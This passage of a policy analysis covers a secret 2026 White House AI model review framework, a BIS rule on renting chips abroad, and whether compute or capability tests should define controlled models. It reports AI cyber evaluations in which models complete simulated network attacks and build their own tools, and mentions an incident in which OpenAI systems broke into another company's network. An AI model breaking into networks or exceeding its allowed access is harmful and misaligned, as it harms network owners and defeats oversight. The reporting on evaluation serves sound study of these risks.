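The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official told reporters that the administration was talking to "many more" companies but did not intend to publish the document. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, the official's reason was that the government did not have to "broadcast" a document to everyone merely because it was unclassified.

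The next day, staff from technology companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms reviewed the framework at the White House, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

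The public knows about the framework's contents through people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework limits covered frontier models to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) cites sources who said that the relevant capabilities are in cybersecurity and hacking, as measured by benchmarks. Its sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but said Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might fall outside it.

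"State-of-the-art" is a relative standard. If it means close to the best model available, a model can stop meeting the definition when competitors overtake it, even though it is as good at hacking as before. The number of covered models would then stay small as the field improved, whereas a threshold set at a fixed level of danger would cover more models every year. The order's wording suggests a fixed threshold, which the NSA could move, so the framework may combine the two approaches. Ramkumar's sources thought developers and the White House might disagree about which models qualify.

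The exclusion of open-weight models is easier to apply but harder to justify as a security measure. Since nobody can recall published weights, a review before release would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one that its developer can switch off. The exclusion makes more sense as industrial policy and as an acknowledgment of the limits of a voluntary system. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) notes that open models did not yet match the most advanced US ones.

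During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment and the developer logs who uses it. The developer's employees would also have limited access. This could address a gap in rules that apply only at release, since developers often use a model internally for months before selling it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, connects the provision with a recent incident in which OpenAI's systems, including an unreleased model, broke into another company's network. But the limit reportedly applies only during the 30-day review. Officials also asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch, so most internal use would already have happened.

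It is also unclear whether foreign governments, including allies, can be trusted partners under the framework. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before its launch, but in October Conner (2026) was still asking, in *The Many Open Questions*, whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The releases of autumn 2026

OpenAI had released its next major model, Astra, by early September. The order does not require officials to announce that they have reviewed or designated a model, so outsiders could not tell from the launch whether Astra was a covered frontier model. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the release added to pressure on the White House to publish the rules. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had just sued to enforce its Freedom of Information Act request for the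 framework and its legal basis.

More than two dozen organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote to President Trump on 9 September. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they asked the government to publish the White House AI framework's standards, requirements and structure, but accepted that it may need to withhold some parts for security reasons. They argued that Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own rules. The White House had still not released it by mid-October.

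On 29 September, President Trump ordered agencies to adopt the term "super intelligence", and technology executives signed a separate accord with the same term in its name, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

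### Whether the review is voluntary

The Center for American Progress argues that the system amounts to licensing. No single step required a developer to get permission, but officials stopped Anthropic from offering two models, asked OpenAI to limit a third two weeks later, and then approved that model's full release. The think tank considers the export controls on Anthropic an implicit threat to every later frontier model. The law firm HSF Kramer also concludes that staying out of the review is risky because the government could suddenly impose export controls. Industry executives told Ramkumar that staying out was risky, especially if someone found a safety problem after the launch.

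Kessler, the head of BIS, supported this argument in July when he told Congress that companies outside the voluntary process now knew what tools his agency had. Companies also face milder pressures. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues find no penalty for declining to take part, but warn that a company that declines might find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner.

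The administration replies that the review is voluntary and points to the disclaimer in section 3. Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system in this order, because he cited no statute allowing one, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. On this view, the disclaimer restates an existing legal limit.

Both sides are partly right. Selling a model without permission is an offence under a true licensing law, whereas a US developer that skips the review breaks no law by launching. It may still receive an is-informed letter afterwards, as Anthropic did. For the few companies that make models of this kind, the difference between needing permission and fearing a letter may be small. "Licensing" poorly describes the position of open-weight developers, or of companies whose closed models are well behind the best.

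The Anthropic case is also weaker evidence of coercion than it first appears. The company had already let officials test Fable 5, so Lutnick's letter was not punishment for refusing to take part. If anything, the letter gave other developers less reason to take part. The Center for American Progress says it is "certain" that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment. That is likely, but OpenAI's public statements mention only the government's request.

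The threat may weaken with time. Export controls restrict foreign users, but Anthropic also shut out Americans in June because it could not tell the two groups apart. HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. With such data, a developer could keep serving Americans after a similar order, although it would still lose its foreign customers. A court might also decide that using a model over the internet is not an export.

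An informal system can still be harder on developers than a formal one. A licensing statute usually sets deadlines, requires the government to explain its decisions, and lets a company appeal a refusal. When a developer agrees to an informal request, a court may have no official decision to review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor had.

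The Center for American Progress is particularly worried about political abuse. It imagines an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that officials have done this, but the order has no rule against it, and there is no public list of partners to check. The think tank accepts that the controls on Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to consider giving presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

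### The case for a secret test, and its costs

A classified test has advantages. If the NSA published its tasks, it might show attackers which operations it believes AI models can carry out, or reveal unrepaired weaknesses in systems. Developers could also train a model to score just below the threshold, as Nvidia designed chips to fit under the limits in 3A090. With a classified test, the NSA can also add a task or change the threshold without publishing a rule or waiting months after a report to Congress, as officials had to do with supercomputers.

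The main problem for developers is that they can't plan. Under the 2025 rule's compute limit, a company could tell before training whether a model would be covered. Under the order, it has to ask officials about a model in development, and the officials prefer to see one that is nearly finished. By then the company has paid for the training and may have promised customers a launch date. Wilson Sonsini points out that the order sets no deadline for an answer and lets officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". A developer that disagrees with a designation would have little evidence to challenge it with.

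Outsiders cannot check the threshold either. GAO could expose the weak evidence for the 2002 supercomputer limit because the limit and the reasons for it were public. An auditor of the NSA's threshold would need a security clearance and might have to keep the conclusions secret. The public also has less evidence from other testers. De Mooy cites a report that, days after the order, the administration told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing its model assessments.

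The order classifies only the benchmarking process, and the White House official's explanation implied that the framework was unclassified. The security argument for hiding test questions does not explain why the public cannot know how long a review lasts or how a hospital becomes a trusted partner.

Secrecy may also favour large companies, as *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) and the September letter both argue. Three companies commented on the draft, while most smaller and open-source developers learned of it from the press. The direct harm to these developers is probably limited, because most of their models are either open or too weak to qualify. The indirect harm could be greater. Some open-weight developers told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Others saw an advantage in avoiding the review.

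### Proposals to open the process

De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review advanced models before release. She compares the order with older export rules, under which officials published a key length or processing speed but kept their assessment methods secret. She similarly proposes that AI developers could consult a public screen based on compute or capability, while the NSA would keep its detailed tests classified. She also asks five questions about the rest of the process.

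| Question | What is publicly known | De Mooy's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Which models qualify? | Reportedly closed, state-of-the-art models that pose a security risk | Publish the types of capability and the standard of evidence |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days, with no rule on extensions | Set a maximum, then allow release unless officials invoke a named legal power |
| Who gets early access? | Roughly 100 organisations | Publish the eligibility criteria |
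| Can a developer appeal? | The order provides no appeal | Give written reasons and allow an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn? | The order requires no reports | Publish yearly statistics and prompt notice of any restriction |

Release by default would make the largest practical difference, because officials would have to justify a delay instead of just not answering. It would also be the riskiest option if testers found something alarming on the last day, though the government could still use its export powers.

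The Federation of American Scientists' main concern is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, which leaves nobody to catch its errors. It suggests that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

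Such assessors would be independent of the companies but less independent of the government. Many of these centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could find technical mistakes in a test but would be less able to resist political pressure over a designation. Their reports might also remain classified, which would leave developers no better able to predict the result.

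The federation's second, simpler proposal is for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does. A water company or regional bank could then see whether it qualified for early access. If the government also published the list of partners, outsiders could compare it with the criteria.

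Some members of Congress want to replace the arrangement. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee advanced models, so that the public can see and question its decisions. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security testing, and it would return to a published threshold of 10^26 operations.

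## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule that restricts advanced chips according to who uses them over the internet, how many they use and for what. It took effect three days later. BIS used the same document to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. A data-centre operator can apply most of the November rule itself, using its customer list and published chip specifications, whereas a developer under Executive Order 14409 has to ask officials whether its model passes a secret threshold.

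### Renting instead of buying

Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even for a data centre elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) repeated in guidance dated 31 May that this requirement still applied, although BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner, because BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that cloud services were not exports.

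Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, built its business on this gap. It filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips into China, which was already illegal.

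The rule came out of a dispute within the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with China. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security normally drafts chip rules and asks other agencies for comments, but this time it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations took this as a sign that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end".

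BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

### The end-use control

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has as its main provision a new section of the EAR, 744.24. Under this section, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted customers. These are companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore a restricted customer, but a Singaporean company with Chinese engineers is not.

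A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the chips' combined score on the measure BIS uses in 3A090. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a customer can use up to 757 of them without exceeding the limit. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit is about 330 chips.

The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for its V3 model add up to about 32 million TPP, or 2.7 times the limit. A laboratory that rented 757 of the same chips could in principle complete the same training without triggering the control, but would need about 2.7 times as long, because the limit applies to computing power at any one time. The 2025 threshold of 10^26 operations applied instead to the total used in training. Chips totalling 12,000,000 TPP perform at most 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so they would need more than four years at that speed to reach 10^26 operations.

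An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing one cluster between two buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts "linked" data centres together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. That would suit many small jobs better than one large training run, because the chips in a large run have to keep exchanging results.

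The control continues to apply after the original sale. Suppose a Thai data centre buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese laboratory, above the limit. The owner then needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand. The EAR treat a change of use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, which lets BIS restrict remote use without calling it an export. BIS did not have to wait for the Remote Access Security Act, which had passed only the House. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule considerably narrows the earlier cloud opinions but does not entirely overturn them.

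Putting the chips in a foreign-made server does not exempt them from US export rules either. Morrison Foerster notes that the usual allowance for small shares of US content does not apply here.

Some data centres were already providing this much computing power to Chinese customers when the rule came out. To continue, they must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for operators that depend on buying new Nvidia chips every year or two. The legal basis for the threat is less certain, because many operators relied on the 2009 opinion when they signed their contracts. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable".

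BIS will review applications to rent chips abroad case by case, but it presumes denial when a Chinese company wants to buy chips above the January 2026 ceilings, such as the B200. The formal review standard is therefore more lenient for renting those chips abroad than for buying them.

### Why recommender systems are exempt

The end-use control does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show each person. BIS explained briefly that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat" as advanced AI models. The agency was concerned about models that could help develop weapons or support cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation".

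The reason is convincing for weapons and hacking, since a program that recommends shoes to shoppers is little use for either. It is weaker for disinformation, because a social media company's recommender determines which false stories spread.

China's export catalogue restricts the same technology to give the government a say when a valuable commercial system goes to foreigners, whereas the United States is deciding which Chinese uses of its chips it can tolerate.

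The exemption also spares some of the data-centre business in Southeast Asia. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that, according to people in the industry, some Malaysian operators were less exposed than others because they host social media and online shopping applications.

### Five countries with a licence requirement of their own

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries. BIS describes all five as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This requirement depends on the destination, so it can apply to a Malaysian bank that wants H100s for its own staff and has no Chinese customers.

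Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from the five-country requirement if suppliers meet reporting conditions. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. The end-use control still applies. For example, a supplier can send chips to an American cloud company in Malaysia without a licence if they are for the company's own work, but it needs one if it knows that the company will rent more than the permitted amount to a Chinese laboratory.

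The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. In November 2026 Marco Rubio held both posts. BIS also said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and listed possible responses, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

Chip designers in the five countries also face more difficulty, because factories now have fewer ways to overcome the 2025 presumption that these designers' advanced processors belong in 3A090.a. This applies when the designer or its parent is based in a place that needs a licence for AI chips.

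### Two Chinese customers in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre in Johor with 1,000 H100s, installed before the rule, and rents all of them to one customer. Their combined TPP is 15,832,000, which is above the limit.

If the customer is a Hangzhou retailer that uses the chips to recommend products, its use is exempt and the operator can continue without a licence. If the customer is a Beijing laboratory training a language model, the operator must obtain a licence by 17 February or reduce the service. Cutting the laboratory's share to 750 chips would give it 11,874,000 TPP, just under the limit.

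Now suppose a supplier wants to ship another 500 H100s for the same customer. The table shows when it would need a licence.

| Situation | Retailer's recommendations | Laboratory's language model |
|---|---|---|
| Customer keeps the 1,000 installed chips | No licence | Licence for the end use |
| Customer cuts back to 750 installed chips | No licence | No licence |
| 500 more chips go to the Malaysian operator | Licence for Malaysia | Licence for Malaysia and for the end use |
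| 500 more chips go to a US-owned operator in Malaysia that already serves the customer with 1,000 | No licence, if the supplier reports | Licence for the end use |
| 500 more chips go to a Japanese operator in Japan that already serves the customer with 1,000 | No licence | Licence for the end use |

The retailer benefits from the exemption only because it rents the chips. If it bought the chips in Johor, its supplier would need a licence under the 2023 rule because the retailer is headquartered in China.

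The hardest case is a retailer that starts using all 1,000 chips to train a language model that answers shoppers' questions. The chips, the customer and the monthly bill would stay the same, but the operator would need a licence. An operator that rents out bare machines often cannot see what programs its customers run, so it would have to rely on contract terms, questions to customers and signs such as a sudden change in network traffic. Ignoring such signs would be risky, because being aware that a use is highly probable counts as knowing about it.

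### The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November document formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, and the worldwide licence requirement for chips. US controls became broader or narrower depending on whether one compares the new rule with the old regulations or with what BIS had been enforcing.

| Transaction | Regulations before November | BIS practice before November | Since 19 November |
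|---|---|---|---|
| H100s for a large Polish data centre with no Chinese customers | Licence required | Not enforced | No licence |
| H100s for a large Malaysian-owned data centre | Licence required | Not enforced | Licence required |
| H100s for a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia | Licence required | Enforced | Licence required |
| Unpublished weights covered by 4E091 | Licence required | Not enforced | Entry removed |

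The regulations became narrower for most countries and for model weights, but the chip controls that BIS enforces became wider, because suppliers to Malaysia and the other four countries now need licences that BIS had not been demanding. The change in enforced controls probably matters more to an exporter.

The new control depends on a part of the 2025 rule that BIS kept. Morrison Foerster points out that advanced chips made abroad with US technology are still subject to the EAR, whatever their destination. Without this provision, BIS would have much less control over a shipment of Nvidia chips from Taiwan to a data centre in Japan.

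Removing 4E091 also changed what BIS controls when a Chinese laboratory trains a model in Malaysia. The licence requirement now applies to the training chips, and the control list has no special entry for the finished weights.

### Country choice, enforcement and cost

BIS has not published evidence for each of the five countries, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out. The article also asks how much diversion BIS could have stopped by better enforcing its existing rules. The Megaspeed case provides some evidence for three of the five. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List. None of the seven was listed under Indonesia or Brazil, so the public case for including those two is weaker.

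The timing of the Megaspeed investigation supports the complaint about enforcement. Tang reports that Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month, but the Entity List designation came almost a year and a half later. A new licence requirement would not have changed the legal status of illegal shipments to China, but it might have helped officials notice them sooner, since a supplier has to identify the buyer before shipping.

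Malaysia has had trouble enforcing the rule. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, first told data centres to comply (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). He also asked Washington to clarify the licence requirements and how they affect services to third parties (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026)). On 1 December he told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rule "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and asked the United States for a list of importers. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) explains that regulators lack complete records of Nvidia's customers in the country. Licence applications and the reports on US companies should give American officials much of this information, but it will help Malaysia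 only if they share it.

Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said his government would not agree to conditions that stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Singapore responded more cautiously. Its ministries said they were consulting affected companies and "do not condone" the use of ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws (EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026)).

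Malaysia could lose a lot of investment. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion (about US$31 billion). Samuel Tan, a property consultant, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective, and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project, speaking anonymously within days of the rule, predicted that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Nobody knew then how many licences BIS would grant. He also said some operators had reserved more electricity than they were sure to need, so part of that capacity may never have been certain.

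Supporters of the rule think its benefits justify such losses. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said the rule would help protect America's lead in AI. BIS called the control "a logical extension" of existing ones, and its case here is strong. If a Chinese laboratory needs permission to put 1,000 H100s in its own Malaysian data centre, it makes little sense to let it rent the same number next door without permission. This argument supports the end-use control, but it does not justify requiring a licence for a Malaysian bank with no Chinese customers.

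## Compute, capability or use: which should define a controlled model

In November 2026, BIS repealed ECCN 4E091, the control list's entry for advanced model weights, and did not replace it. If officials write a new entry, they will have to decide whether to define a sensitive model by how much computation went into it, what it can do, or what its customers do with it. They could also regulate the developer instead of the model.

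An ideal definition would let a developer tell before release whether its model is covered, and let officials measure the same thing and get the same answer. It would cover dangerous models but not harmless ones, and a developer could not escape it with a small change that left the model dangerous. None of the four options does well on all of these criteria.

| Definition | Known before release? | Measurable? | Tracks danger? | Hard to game? |
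|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, usually before training | Mostly, with disputes over what to count | Loosely for general models, badly for specialised ones | No |
| Capability test | Only when the model is nearly finished | Yes for the score, less so for the ability behind it | Well, for the abilities tested | Partly, if the questions stay secret |
| Use or customer | No | Only with evidence about the customer | Well, when the use is known | No, because customers can lie |
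| Size of the developer | Yes, from its budget | Yes, from its accounts | Loosely | Fairly |

### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 for using compute thresholds as a cheap first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, summarises the attraction as letting a regulator single out the few potentially dangerous systems and leave the great majority alone. Some mistakes are tolerable in a first filter. If it picks out a harmless model, the result is an unnecessary evaluation.

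The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, and it gives that developer extra duties. Executive Order 14110 attached only reporting duties to its compute limit, but under ECCN 4E091, wrongly classifying a model as controlled could have blocked a sale.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) accept that the law often relies on proxies, but they think training compute is becoming a worse one. No research shows that models become especially likely to cause a catastrophe at 10^26 operations. Supporters of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that used this threshold, mostly defended it as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers.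 The smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold.

Compute is also harder to count than it was. When lawmakers first adopted thresholds, most people assumed that pre-training used about 99% of a model's training compute. By mid-2025 industry observers thought later training used 10% to 20%, and many expected that share to grow. The 2025 export rule covered how to count data generated by another model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases. A training run may fail and restart from an earlier point. A future model may keep learning after its release, so that running it also trains it. A developer may use a covered model to discover a better design, then train a successor with too little compute to reach the limit. Officials could settle each of these cases, but governments might disagree, and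 developers would have a reason to choose whichever reading kept their models below the limit.

### Inference scaling

Ord's objection concerns inference, the computation that a finished model uses to produce answers. A developer or user can often get better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. Ord cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb. If a developer trains a model with T operations and someone then multiplies its usual inference by a factor k, the model performs roughly like one trained with

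T × k^0.7

operations. Suppose a model took 10^24 operations to train, one hundredth of the limit in the 2025 export rule. With 10,000 times the usual inference, it performs like a model trained with 10^24 × 10^2.8, or about 6 × 10^26, operations. With an exponent of 0.5, the low end of the research, the result would be exactly 10^26. A model trained with 10^25 operations would need only about 27 times the usual inference to match one at the limit.

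This is a serious problem for a control aimed at cyberattacks. Few companies could afford to use 10,000 times as much inference for every customer, but an attacker might do it for a few important tasks. Extra inference also helps most on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which include much of programming.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the main compute thresholds in Europe, the United States and Britain counts inference. The paper also discusses work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified three other ways to build a leading model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, and expanding a trained model. A careful rule could count the computation behind all three, but extra inference adds nothing to a training count, however officials define it.

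Defenders of thresholds can reply that many methods of scaling inference reach a plateau, after which more computation adds little, and that raising the plateau takes skilled research. But Ord noted that this research was moving quickly, and that OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. A regulator could also count inference compute toward the threshold, but the same model would then be above the limit for one user and below it for another, so the rule would restrict ways of using a model rather than the model itself.

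Ord suggests a compromise with two thresholds. The rule would cover every model above 10^26 operations, and also any model above a lower figure, such as 10^24, that its developer has trained to benefit from heavy inference. This would probably have worked for o1, but developers now train so many models to reason that the lower threshold would decide most cases.

Inference scaling also changes which part of an AI system is worth controlling. If a model needs a lot of compute to run, someone who steals its weights still has to pay for the chips, which makes the weights less valuable and the chips more valuable. The limit on rented chips that BIS adopted in November 2026 suits this better than 4E091 did, because it applies whether a Chinese customer is training or running a model.

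### Small and specialised systems

Another objection is that some dangerous systems need little compute of any kind. Gupta and Reddie argue in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that US policy has confused the risk from AI with the size of language models. They report that Ukraine's military uses models with millions of weights, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. These run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer roughly a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. They also describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. Researchers have also shown that AI built for drug discovery can generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds.

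A compute threshold low enough to cover a model that finds ships in photographs would also cover student projects, so it would be impractical. A separate rule for specialised systems, like the one Executive Order 14110 had for biology models, has to name the field, so it has the weaknesses of the functional definitions that BIS tried in 2020. Software built for a weapon may also fall under the separate US controls on arms exports, which makes the gap left by a compute threshold smaller than Gupta and Reddie suggest.

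Their evidence about efficient general models is weaker. They point out that Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules. But DeepSeek's chips complied only because the 2022 limit was badly designed, so we can learn little from the case about whether training compute predicts what a model can do.

Gupta and Reddie also argue that because officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, they had no evidence to defend the limit with when priorities changed, and a security measure became something to negotiate with industry. The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule and the chip ceilings of January 2026 both fit this account. A capability definition might not prevent such bargaining, since officials would still have to choose a threshold.

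### What a capability test measures

A capability definition describes something a model can do. OpenAI has published one for its own use. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

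Nobody can measure this directly without attacking real systems, so testers use substitutes. Gupta and Reddie describe a benchmark as a combination of a dataset, a scoring method, test conditions and hardware. Changing any of these can change the result. What the test asks for also matters. One well-known benchmark for weapons of mass destruction asks questions about hazardous subjects, and a model might answer them all correctly without being able to design a workable way to make a weapon.

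The two main kinds of cyber test used by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) are narrow tasks and cyber ranges. A narrow task tests a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 of them, from problems for a data analyst with no security training to problems for people with more than ten years' experience. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model must carry out a whole attack step by step. If a model stalls in a range, the testers can't always tell whether it lacked the skill for that step or lost track of a long plan.

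### The Kimi K3 assessment

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI planned to publish by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July, reports two tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and gives credit for each stage the model reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for cyber work. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

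The other test used a range called "The Last Ones", which involves a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The testers gave Kimi K3 access to the network and let it process up to 100 million tokens in each attempt. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished it in six and seven of ten.

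These results are preliminary. The testers ran only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wide margin of error. The testers switched off the safeguards around the US models, which the public can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The range is easier to attack than a real company's network because it was built with a way in, nobody defends it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

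A regulator could reach opposite conclusions from the same figures, depending on which capability the law names. Kimi K3 would be controlled if the law covered any model that can complete the range, but not if it covered only models that can achieve arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench. The result could also depend on chance, because a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts over the long run will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Two laboratories could therefore run the same test on such a model and disagree about whether it needs a licence.

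### How quickly a test becomes too easy

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the cyber range "The Last Ones". According to appsecadventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), it succeeded in three of ten attempts, and the next best model got halfway on average. By late July, at least four closed models and one open-weight model had completed the range.

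AISI meanwhile built a harder range, called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The earlier range contained a planted route for the attacker, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has none, so a model has to find a weakness that the network's builders did not intend.

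The new range did not hold back the first strong models that AISI tried on it.

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results as a rapid advance since April.

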